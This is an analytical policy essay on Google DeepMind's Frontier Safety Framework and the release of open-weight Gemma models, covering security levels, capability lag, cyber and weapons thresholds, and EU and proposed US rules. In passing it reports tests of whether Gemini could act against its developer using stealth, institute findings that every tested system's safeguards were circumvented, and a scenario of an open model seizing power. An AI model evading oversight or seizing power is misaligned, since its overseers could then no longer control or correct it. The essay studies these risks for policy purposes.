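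Google grades security on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. In 2025 Google recommended security level 2 for models that reach a critical level of capability for weapons or cyber attacks, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could fully automate a research team's work. In April 2026 it raised the recommendation for misuse to "2+", which may include background checks, teams that look for disloyal employees and round-the-clock responses to intrusions.

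Google's reason for not setting a higher security level for weapons applies poorly to open models. Google expects help with weapons to benefit people with low to medium resources the most, and it thinks those people are unlikely to be able to steal well-guarded weights, so moderate security is enough to stop them. If Google published the weights, they would not need to steal them. Its reason for the security level it set for cyber applies better to open models. Google expects automated defences to improve in response to a theft, and defenders could respond to an open release in much the same way.

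### Whether Google can publish a model that needs guarding

The argument that the framework rules out dangerous open releases has two premises:

1. A model that reaches a critical level must have its weights protected to the recommended standard.
2. Publishing the weights ends that protection.

Therefore, Google can't publish a model that reaches a critical level. If this were right, the framework would set an absolute limit, and it wouldn't matter how far Gemma trailed Gemini or what other companies had released.

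The second premise is true by definition, but Google has weakened the first over time.

| Version | What it provides for open weights and weaker security |
|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | No exception for open release, but no security level assigned to any critical level |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Google may adjust the recommended security if the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, or if similar models are widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
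| 3.0, September 2025 | The exception for open release joins the conditions for accepting a model's risk; similar public models count if they have weaker security |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same exceptions, with the one for open release extended to the new, lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels |

Version 1.0 of the framework comes closest to a ban on open release. A ban is a natural inference from the text, but Google never stated one. It wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold too early, it would pause work or add other protocols to ensure that models "will not reach CCLs [Critical Capability Levels] without appropriate security mitigations". But it had not yet decided which mitigations were appropriate for each level, and the lowest grade on its security scale was ordinary industry practice.

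Google settled on security levels in version 2.0 and added the exception for open release in the same document. It later loosened the wording about similar models. Under version 2.0, Google could cite another company's model to justify weaker protection only if that model had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, whereas version 3.0 required only that the other model have weaker security. Read literally, the new wording lets Google cite a model that has already helped someone do serious harm. Google didn't explain the change in the document.

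Under version 3.1, Google accepts the risk of releasing a model that has passed a misuse level if the model meets two conditions. The first concerns security, and Google can meet it by protecting the weights to the recommended standard, by judging some other protection adequate, or by judging that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The third option requires no protection, so the first premise is false.

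The other condition, which makes no exception for open weights, is that deployment safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it is releasing the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. An open model does badly on the first two, since users can remove its safeguards and anyone can download it. Google would have to rely mostly on the record of past misuse or on the comparison with other public models, and in practice that comparison could decide whether it publishes a dangerous Gemma.

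The rule is stricter for models that could speed up AI research. In listing the factors it considers when judging deployment safeguards for them, Google left out other companies' models, so it couldn't excuse poor safeguards by citing a rival's model.

The critical levels for misuse are still absolute, so a rival's release can affect what Google does next but not whether Gemma has reached one. Below these levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for deployment and doesn't distinguish between open and closed release. The framework would therefore allow Google to release a Gemma as capable as the best Gemini if neither had reached a critical level.

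The trailing test does have a small role, because in version 3.1 Google defines frontier models as those whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Google promises a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, apart from some small, low-risk releases. For models behind the frontier, it says only that it "may" run a preliminary check to see whether they need a full assessment. The levels still apply to Gemma, but if it trails Gemini by enough, Google hasn't promised to check whether it has reached one.

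This is a reasonable shortcut while Gemini is below every level, because a model that is weaker in the relevant ways should be below them too. It stops being safe once Gemini reaches a level and Google relies on safeguards to manage the risk. Gemma could then be weaker than Gemini and still have reached the same level, and Google could not enforce safeguards on it.

There is a case for keeping an exception, since a strict ban would stop Google from publishing a model even if an equally dangerous one were already on millions of computers, or if the model helped defenders much more than attackers. But Google wrote no method for weighing the benefits against the risks and gave no outsider a say in the result. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the stronger security standard but finds that the framework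 still relies on internal judgment. The reviewer adds that Google doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

### When other developers leave their weights unguarded

In version 2.0 of the framework, Google also wrote that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them, and that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on" whether others adopted similar protocols. Google removed the second statement in version 3.0 but kept the first, and in version 3.1 it still warns that its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

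Suppose five companies each have a model that could help an amateur make a weapon, and all five guard their weights. If one of them publishes its weights, anyone can get that ability, however well the other four guard theirs. Each of the four can then truthfully argue that its own security achieves little, at least against this threat.

This reintroduces a relative criterion. A model that was too dangerous to publish could become acceptable, with no change in its abilities, because a competitor published something similar. If a future Gemma reached Google's critical level for cyber attacks, Google could plausibly cite Kimi K3.1 Pro, the downloadable model that did so well in AISI's hacking tests, as a similar model with weaker security, provided that Kimi's abilities were comparable.

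The same passage is also an argument for restraint. Google presents its security levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. If it were the first company to publish a model past a critical level, it would make everyone else's protection less useful. A company can therefore use Google's reasoning to excuse publishing such a model only if others have already done so.

Version 3.0 improved the framework by deleting wording from version 2.0 that, taken literally, allowed Google to drop the entire framework if its competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Since then, competitors' behaviour has affected particular judgments about security and risk, but Google's commitment to the framework as a whole has no longer depended on it.

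### What Google has disclosed about Gemma 4

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions the framework in one sentence, where the team writes that it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing" while upholding the framework's commitments. The report cites Google's 2024 announcement of the framework, although Google had published three newer versions by the time the report came out in July 2026. This is probably an old citation that nobody updated, but it is awkward because the 2024 version has no exception for open release.

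Google DeepMind gives no result for any Critical Capability Level and doesn't state that Gemma 4 is below all of them. The safety evaluation section of the model card, the summary that accompanies the download, lists five kinds of content the company's policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google DeepMind reports "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category but gives no figures.

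A model could pass all of these content tests and still exceed a critical level once someone removed its refusals. To check for this, Google would need to train a version of Gemma not to refuse and then test that version, but the report describes no such test.

Google disclosed more about its testing of earlier, weaker models. It named the dangerous abilities it had tested for when it launched the first Gemma, and later published scores for Gemma 2. Such results would be more useful now because Gemma 4 is far more capable than either model.

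The silence has several possible explanations. The team wrote that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini, so Google may have tested it against the critical levels, found that it reached none and left this out. Google may instead have decided that Gemma was too far behind Gemini to need a full assessment. Gemma may also have reached a level and Google applied the exception for open release, but this seems much less likely because Google would first have had to write a safety case, a formal argument that it had reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. The framework doesn't oblige Google to publish any of these decisions. Google could clear up most of the uncertainty by adding a sentence to the model card on whether it tested Gemma 4, with its refusals removed, against the critical levels and what it found.

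## What a delay buys when the danger line is fixed

If Gemma trails Gemini by a year, it will gain any dangerous ability a year after Gemini does. The delay may still help, because people can use the year to repair software, tighten controls on the sale of dangerous materials and find out how much harm the new ability causes. But although a year is plenty of time to fix one program, it is far too little to re-equip a country's hospitals. The problem may also be close. On science questions, the largest Gemma 4 matches the first Gemini model to set off Google's alert for cyber attacks.

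### The same line, crossed later

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. Gemini reaches that level at time t, and Gemma follows with lag L. Then

Gemma reaches the level at t + L

If Gemini reaches the danger line in January 2028 and Gemma lags it by 12 months, Gemma reaches the line in January 2029. By then Gemini has improved again, so Gemma is still a year behind and still passes the trailing test. A longer lag would only postpone this. The trailing test would keep Gemma below the line for good only if Gemini stopped improving soon after crossing it.

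In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why abilities spread in this way. Better chips and training methods make any given level of ability cheaper to reach, so more developers can afford it, while the biggest spenders can afford a higher level. The richest companies therefore reach each new ability first, but others soon follow. To use invented numbers, if a level costs $300 million to reach today and the cost falls by two thirds a year, it will cost $100 million next year and about $11 million in three years.

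Google has released new generations of Gemma between four and thirteen months apart so far, so Gemma would actually cross the danger line with its first release after t + L. That can add some months to the delay.

### Gemini's alerts so far

Google has published enough about Gemini to put dates into the model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company judges cyber attacks. Google studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from scouting the target to the attacker's final actions. Experts estimated what each phase cost and how much of it AI could take over. Google then gives Gemini hacking challenges suited to an experienced professional and uses the results to estimate how much Gemini would save an attacker.

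Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro was also past it, having solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's original set, but it couldn't complete any of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the next version was better still at hacking and remained below the critical level, in a passage that ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reproduces. (ConductAtlas tracks changes in technology companies' documents.)

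Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer before it answers, triggered the first alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical level itself, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't.

Google has reported less concerning results in its other risk domains. Gemini 3 Pro was well below the alert threshold for AI research and not significantly better at manipulating people than earlier models. In exploratory tests of whether a model could act against its developer, it passed 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and 1 of 4 on stealth. A year later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating parts of the work.

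The table adds two possible lags, twelve months and six months, to the cyber and weapons results. Twelve months is Gemma 4's measured lag on knowledge tests, and six months is within the range for its handling of long texts. The dates are the models' release dates, except for those of Deep Think, which comes from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which comes from that model's card.

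| Gemini model | Date | Result | Gemma, 12 months behind | Gemma, 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | First to reach the cyber alert threshold | March 2026 | September 2025 |
| 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | First to reach the weapons alert threshold, under the method of the time | August 2026 | February 2026 |
| 3 Pro | November 2025 | Solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges | November 2026 | May 2026 |
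| 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Better at hacking than 3 Pro, below the critical level | February 2027 | August 2026 |

The first row is more than a forecast because the 12-month lag comes from comparing Gemma 4 with the model in that row, the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If hacking ability rises in step with science scores, the largest Gemma 4 was at or near Google's cyber alert threshold when it was released for download. If the next generation arrives in April 2027 and again trails by a year, it will be past every row in the table.

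With Gemini, an alert is a warning that gives Google time to prepare safeguards before the next assessment. If an open model did poorly in that assessment, Google could not change the copies people had already downloaded.

The line has also moved. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the weapons alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research. Google had revised its method in between to focus more directly on the extra harm a model might cause in the world and less on its ability in isolation. The new method may well be better, but it also means that a Gemma as capable as Deep Think, which would have set off an alert in August 2025, might not set one off today. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that companies find it challenging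 to set and evaluate thresholds for advanced cyber risks.

For manipulation, Google has no long record to project from. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the first critical level for it only that September.

### Why equal scores may not mean equal danger

All these projections assume that Gemma trails Gemini by the same number of months in dangerous skills as on general benchmarks. Google's results on two tests of laboratory biology give a reason to doubt this. Gemini 3 Pro improved on LAB-Bench, particularly at planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA, but its score on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments did not change significantly. A Gemma model could catch up with Gemini on the first test and remain well behind on the second.

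Google describes the knowledge in its multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) supports this. In early 2024, models began to beat people with biology doctorates on the British government institute's open-ended questions. In December 2025, the institute reported that models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. They could find the right sequences in online databases but sometimes joined them in the wrong order.

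Gemma's lag is probably longer for some dangers, because small models are weak at recalling facts and at long tasks, and a difficult experiment can fail over one obscure detail.

Other considerations suggest a shorter lag. An attacker can fine-tune Gemma on hacking problems and give it manuals to make up for the facts it lacks. The lag also depends on who uses the model. Outside experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro for chemical and biological risks found that it might save time for people with technical training, but that it gave people with less training minimal help and sometimes hindered them. If Gemma follows the same pattern, its first dangerous users will be people who already have technical training.

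The true lag for hacking or biology could be several months longer or shorter than twelve months. Google could replace the guess with a measurement by removing the largest Gemma 4's refusals and giving it the same 12 hard hacking challenges that it gave Gemini.

### When the frontier doubles every 3.6 months

A second way to fill in the model is to use the length of task that AI can handle. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, calls this the time horizon, defined as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

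If d is the doubling time and a second model trails by L months, then

frontier's horizon ÷ trailing model's horizon = 2^(L/d)

If the trailing model is 12 months behind (L = 12) and task length doubles every 3.6 months (d = 3.6), it is 3.3 doublings behind and handles tasks about a tenth as long (2^3.3 ≈ 10). When the frontier model can handle tasks of 27 hours, most of a working week, the trailing model can handle tasks of 2.7 hours, or about a morning.

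Suppose some serious attack needs a horizon of 54 hours. The frontier is one doubling away from that and reaches it in about March 2027. The trailing model then manages only 5.4 hours and seems harmless, but a year later it reaches 54 hours too. The attack is no harder by then unless defenders have made it harder.

When the frontier advances faster, its lead over the trailing model looks wider even though the delay is the same. In 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, possibly faster. The table shows how many times longer the frontier's tasks are than the trailing model's at the two speeds.

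| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 102 times |

The length of the delay therefore depends on how Google words its rule. If Gemma had to stay a year behind, the delay would be a year at either speed. If Gemma's tasks could be at most half as long as Gemini's, the delay would be one doubling time, which is eight months at the slower speed and less than four at the faster one. The second rule would give defenders the least time when AI was improving fastest.

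The table also shows why Google can't choose a very long lag. At the faster speed, a model two years behind would handle tasks about a hundredth as long as those a frontier model could, and few developers would want it. Most of the benefits that justify releasing Gemma depend on it being reasonably up to date.

These horizons measure software work at a 50% success rate. They aren't forecasts of when a model could help someone build a weapon, which also requires equipment, materials and practical skill.

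### What people can do with the time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) for the period between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She argues that governments usually can't permanently stop an ability from spreading, at least without very intrusive controls, and would do better to prepare while few people have it. On this view, a delay succeeds if the ability does less damage once it is widely available.

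Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon shows how this could work. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google gave the model first to trusted security specialists through its Fairwind Program, without the restrictions that other customers would face. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. If a Gemma model equally good at finding flaws came out a year after Argon, it would appear in about October 2027. If the software's maker fixes the flaw and hospitals install the update before then, attackers using that Gemma model won't be able to exploit the flaw in those hospitals.

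The closed model has to come first for this to happen. If Google had published Argon's weights on the day it found the flaw, hospitals and criminals would have started with the same tool at the same time. Defenders got only 13 days before the general release that Kavukcuoglu announced. Google also gave its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected defenders first, and Franzen reported that Google meant to use the restricted period to gather feedback and improve its guardrails. Thirteen days may be enough to adjust a filter but is rarely enough to update every hospital, so most of the repairs would have to happen during the longer wait before an open model catches up.

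A lag also gives researchers time for slow experiments. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro drew on preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted physical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. Some had help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had only the internet. A trial like this takes months, and Google was already releasing a newer Gemini when the results arrived. That timing is a nuisance for a closed model, but the early results on Gemini 2.5 Pro were potentially useful for Gemma because they were available by November 2025, about five months before Google released a Gemma with science scores similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

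Deep Think is another example. Google released it with safeguards while unsure whether it had reached the critical level for weapons, and had finished the analysis by November 2025. Google could wait until after release for the answer because it could still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. If Deep Think had been a Gemma model, Google would have needed the answer before release. A lag lets the company work out such answers on Gemini and apply them to Gemma, provided it tests whether the two are alike in the relevant skill.

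Defenders can prepare for biological threats too. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and compare their orders with known dangerous sequences. Health services can stockpile protective equipment and get better at detecting unusual outbreaks. None of this needs a perfect forecast of the open model's abilities, and much of it would also be useful in a natural epidemic.

### When a year is too short

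A delay protects nobody by itself. Suppose it takes n months after Gemini reaches the dangerous level for anyone to notice, and then T months to put a defence in place. If n + T is longer than the lag, people are exposed for

n + T − L months

after the open model arrives. The times below are invented, but they show how much depends on the kind of defence.

| Defence | Months to notice (n) | Months to act (T) | Exposure with a 12-month lag | Exposure with a 6-month lag |
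|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one flaw in widely used software | 1 | 3 | None | None |
| Retraining a bank's security staff | 2 | 6 | None | 2 months |
| Passing and enforcing a law on DNA orders | 3 | 24 | 15 months | 21 months |
| Replacing outdated hospital equipment | 1 | 36 | 25 months | 31 months |

A delay that is too short still helps, because each month of waiting shortens the exposure by a month. But even a two-year delay would leave hospital equipment exposed for 13 months.

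Defences are often slow for mundane reasons. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The affected hospitals had not installed the fix or were running old systems. Medicine can be slower still. The first Covid vaccines took about eleven months to go from a published genome to approval. That was extraordinarily fast, and the developers knew which virus they were fighting, while someone preparing for an AI-assisted attack in a year's time wouldn't know what the threat would be.

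The preparation time a delay adds also depends on which open models an attacker can run. Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking. For an attacker with a good server, the preparation time ends when anyone publishes the first capable open model, so holding Gemma back for a full year adds little. The delay could add several months for an attacker with only a gaming computer, because Gemma may be the first model of that strength that can run on one.

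If the lag is shrinking, Gemma can gain dangerous abilities at the same time even though Gemini gained them months apart. Suppose Gemini becomes able to help with one kind of attack in January 2027 and another in July 2027, and the lag is 12 months for the first but only 6 for the second. Gemma then gains both abilities in January 2028, and defenders who expected to deal with them one at a time must deal with both at once. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the general gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months according to outside data.

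People can also attack a model's safeguards before an open release. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although of two models released six months apart, one took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. A determined group can therefore get some dangerous help from a closed model at time t. The delay mainly holds back people without the skill or patience to do that, but it is still useful because there are many more of them.

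Finally, the trailing test doesn't require anyone to use the delay. Google would satisfy it by waiting twelve months, even if it did nothing else and no hospital updated its software.

### Hassabis's eighteen months

In July 2026 Hassabis described current AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He said that within 18 months, the same cyber abilities and far graver biological and nuclear threats could be inside open models that no government could control. The 18-month figure comes from Axios' paraphrase. Hassabis's own essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published at the same time, says more vaguely that nuclear and biological risks "may soon emerge".

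Eighteen months from then is January 2028, which is consistent with his 2024 forecast that open models would become dangerous in two to four years. Under the threshold model, if open models trail by a year and have these abilities in January 2028, the best closed models must have them by about January 2027. With a lag of four to seven months, the date is between June and September 2027. Hassabis didn't say this explicitly, but he did stress to Axios that more powerful closed models would also bring risks.

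He proposed a US standards body that would test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first. It would apply to both open and closed models, but only those that met certain benchmark scores, which the body would update regularly as AI improved.

This is the trailing test in another form. Suppose the body sets its bar in 2027 at the point where models begin to give real help with biological weapons, and tests a new Gemini that reaches it. In 2028 it raises the bar to keep up with the frontier. A Gemma that reaches the 2027 level that year falls below the new bar, so nobody has to test it, even though people can copy its weights, unlike Gemini's. Keeping the old bar for open models would easily close this gap, and Hassabis's plan leaves room for that because it allows stricter rules if the situation demands them.

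### Where a steady lag helps most

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), makes a good case that a steady lag protects against one kind of danger, an open model that tries to seize power for itself. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open one, and he expects that gap to last. If the developers of closed models have made theirs trustworthy, which he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to do, those models will have six months to warn people and plan a defence, and they will still be stronger than the open model after that.

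A rogue model has to beat its opponents, so its relative strength matters, and a permanent lag keeps it weaker than they are. At METR's doubling rate, defenders six months ahead would have models that could handle tasks about three times as long as the rogue model could. But a recipe for a nerve agent works just as well when someone else has a better model, so the lag gives defenders only a head start. Hacking falls in between. Better models can find and repair flaws before weaker ones exploit them, but this helps only if the software's owners apply the repairs.

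Alexander worries more about human misuse than about AI takeover, but he still opposes putting political effort into a ban in advance because he expects governments to react to the first serious incident. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median death toll in the incidents he looked at was zero. He expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would prompt a ban before a large one became possible.

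He acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so the small warning might never come. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings. If each took 3.6 months, as METR found for software, the whole climb would last about 32 months, or 2.7 years. With attempts arriving at random at an average rate of r a year,

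chance of no attempt during the climb = e^(−2.7r)

The chance of getting no warning depends heavily on how often somebody tries, which nobody knows well. It is about 7% if somebody tries once a year on average, and about 76% if somebody tries once a decade. Alexander thinks better tools would also encourage more attempts. There is no good evidence that help with weapons grows at the same rate as performance on METR's software tasks.

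The timing of the warning matters even more for open models than for closed ones. If the first attack comes when models make bioterrorists twice as effective, a ban on further releases would leave them with fairly weak help. If it comes when models make them 500 times as effective, a ban would stop the next release, but anyone who had already downloaded the current model could keep using it.

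## Other release rules, applied to the same model

Most of the release rules that companies, governments and researchers have proposed would probably let Google publish a Gemma model as capable as a Gemini model that had set off a cyber alert. Some wouldn't require Google to test the new model's hacking ability first. This section applies the rules to one hypothetical model to show how they differ.

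### The invented Gemma

It is April 2027, and Google has finished a new Gemma with 31 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion word fragments. Google knows the following:

- On general benchmarks, the new Gemma equals a Gemini model from January 2026, here called the older Gemini. Google's newest Gemini is far better than both.
- The older Gemini crossed Google's alert threshold for cyber attacks. Google investigated and concluded that it had reached no Critical Capability Level.
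- Another company published an open-weight model with similar general scores three months ago. It needs a server, while the new Gemma runs on one gaming card.
- Nobody has published hacking scores for the new Gemma or for the open rival.

| Rule | Decision on the new Gemma | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing test | Publish | Dated general scores for Gemma and Gemini |
| Availability test | Publish if general scores are enough, otherwise undecided | Hacking scores for Gemma and the open rival |
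| EU clause on "similarly safe" models | Probably no shortcut, so a full risk assessment, if EU law covers the model at all | Training compute, and hacking tests that allow for removed safeguards |
| Hassabis's standards body | Probably no test required | Scores on the body's current benchmarks |
| Tiered release | Publish, or restrict to approved users, depending on where the danger line is | Hacking tests with refusals removed, and an agreed line |
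| Openness by default | Publish, perhaps after outside testing | Strong evidence of harm from anyone who wants a restriction |

### Google's two tests

The new Gemma easily passes the trailing test because it is 15 months behind Gemini, more than the year Hassabis suggested in 2024. Google can show this with benchmark scores it already has. The older Gemini's cyber alert doesn't affect the result. Google could apply the test in an afternoon, but it would learn nothing new about what the model can do.

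The result of the availability test depends on how the models are compared. Google's early Gemma reports referred only to larger or more powerful systems in general, and the open rival meets that standard. A stricter test would compare the two models' hacking ability. It could give a different result, because similar general scores can be misleading about hacking, as they were with Kimi K3.

To apply the stricter version, Google would have to remove both models' refusals and give them the same attacks to carry out. The new Gemma would fail if it did much better than the rival. If the two did equally well, Gemma would pass for attackers with servers, but Google would still have to consider people who can run Gemma but not the rival.

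### The EU's clause on "similarly safe" models

The EU has a formal rule that lets a developer rely on the safety of an earlier model. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced abilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google as a signatory. The underlying rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

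A developer first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
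3. Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three more:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
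3. No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

The developer must also leave a margin for errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

With this status, the developer can skip independent evaluation before release and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for the status on every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models.

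*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the clause using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as an example of models a company might train together. If the company can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it needn't prove everything again for Sonnet. This is sensible for a family of closed models.

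Gemma is a harder case because publishing its weights changes the safeguards. The older Gemini could serve as the reference if Google had completed its assessment, and the new Gemma might meet the condition on scores. But Samwald and colleagues list release strategy and the ease of removing guardrails among possible sources of systemic risk. A closed Gemini with account checks and an open Gemma without them differ on both, so Google would probably fail the last condition for cyber attacks and have to do the full assessment.

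Google could answer that if the older Gemini was harmless even without its safeguards, removing them from an equally capable Gemma might add no material risk. To support that argument, Google would need hacking test results for both models with their refusals removed, and it would have to allow for what outsiders could add by fine-tuning.

Using an earlier Gemma as the reference would solve the problem of different safeguards, but the new model would score higher. Using the open rival would also be difficult. Google could inspect its weights but would need the rest of the information required for a full assessment, and a rival released after July 2025 would need to have gone through the EU process. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Relying on a competitor's model is therefore much harder under the code than it was in the Gemma reports.

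The code does exempt a developer from protecting a model's weights if people can already download a more capable model. The new Gemma only equals its rival, so Google would have to protect the weights from theft until it published them.

Google would still have to judge the systemic risks acceptable before publishing the model, with safeguards robust enough for the way it planned to release it. One safeguard the code suggests is to withhold the weights at first and widen access in stages, which resembles the guideline Google described to the US government in 2024.

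### Whether the EU rules would cover Gemma

All of this applies only if the new Gemma counts as a model with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. For an ordinary language model, a standard estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments of training text

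The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each word fragment and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The largest Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters and Google trained it on 14 trillion word fragments, so

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24

This is less than a quarter of the threshold. The invented Gemma comes to about 3.7 × 10^24, also well below it. Google's report on Gemma 4 doesn't state how much text the team used, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for the real model. With 31 billion parameters, it would have reached the threshold if trained on about 54 trillion word fragments, nearly four times as many as Gemma 3. That seems unlikely, though the estimate leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which may have used a lot of computation.

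Distillation makes compute an especially poor guide to Gemma's abilities. The Commission lets developers leave out the operations used to train a teacher model, so Google could train a Gemini model with far more than 10^25 operations and use it to teach a Gemma model that stayed below the threshold. But if the teacher's operations counted in full, a tiny model for phones could face the same duties as the best Gemini.

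The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter also wanted the threshold changed, but for a different reason. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, and suggested considering thresholds based on ability as well as compute. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

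The experts were concerned that the threshold would catch too many ordinary models, but it may also miss a capable one like Gemma 4. In July 2025 they named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of the advanced models the duties were meant for. Nine months later, Gemma 4 matched the first version of that model on science questions, quite possibly without crossing the compute threshold.

A test based on ability would help only if the required level stayed fixed. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the required level rises as those models improve. By April 2026, a model as good as the first Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can still decide that a model below the compute threshold has an equivalent impact, but someone would first have to notice what the model could do.

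### A testing line that moves with the frontier

The same problem affects the US standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money. According to Axios, most board members would be independent, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

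The body would test only "Frontier-class" models, meaning those that score highly enough on its regularly updated benchmarks, whether open or closed. Testing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the US.

Suppose the body tests every model that can complete tasks at least half as long as the best model can. In January 2026, it would have tested the older Gemini, which was then at the frontier. By April 2027, the new Gemma can do tasks as long as the older Gemini could. But if task lengths have doubled every 3.6 months, the best models can now do tasks about 18 times as long, so the new Gemma is far below the threshold for testing.

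More generally, let f be the fraction of the best model's task length that a model must reach to qualify, and d the doubling time. A model escapes testing once it trails by more than

d × log₂(1/f) months

At the 3.6-month rate, a threshold of one half exempts any model more than 3.6 months behind. To keep testing models a year behind, the body would have to set the threshold at about one tenth, which would require testing many more models, including some from the startups and universities that Hassabis wants to spare.

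The body might not be able to tell that the new Gemma would once have qualified. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months, and replacing benchmarks once they are out of date or most models do well on them. That is good practice for comparing the newest models, but unless the body keeps running the old tests on open models, it won't have scores for the new Gemma and the older Gemini on the same scale.

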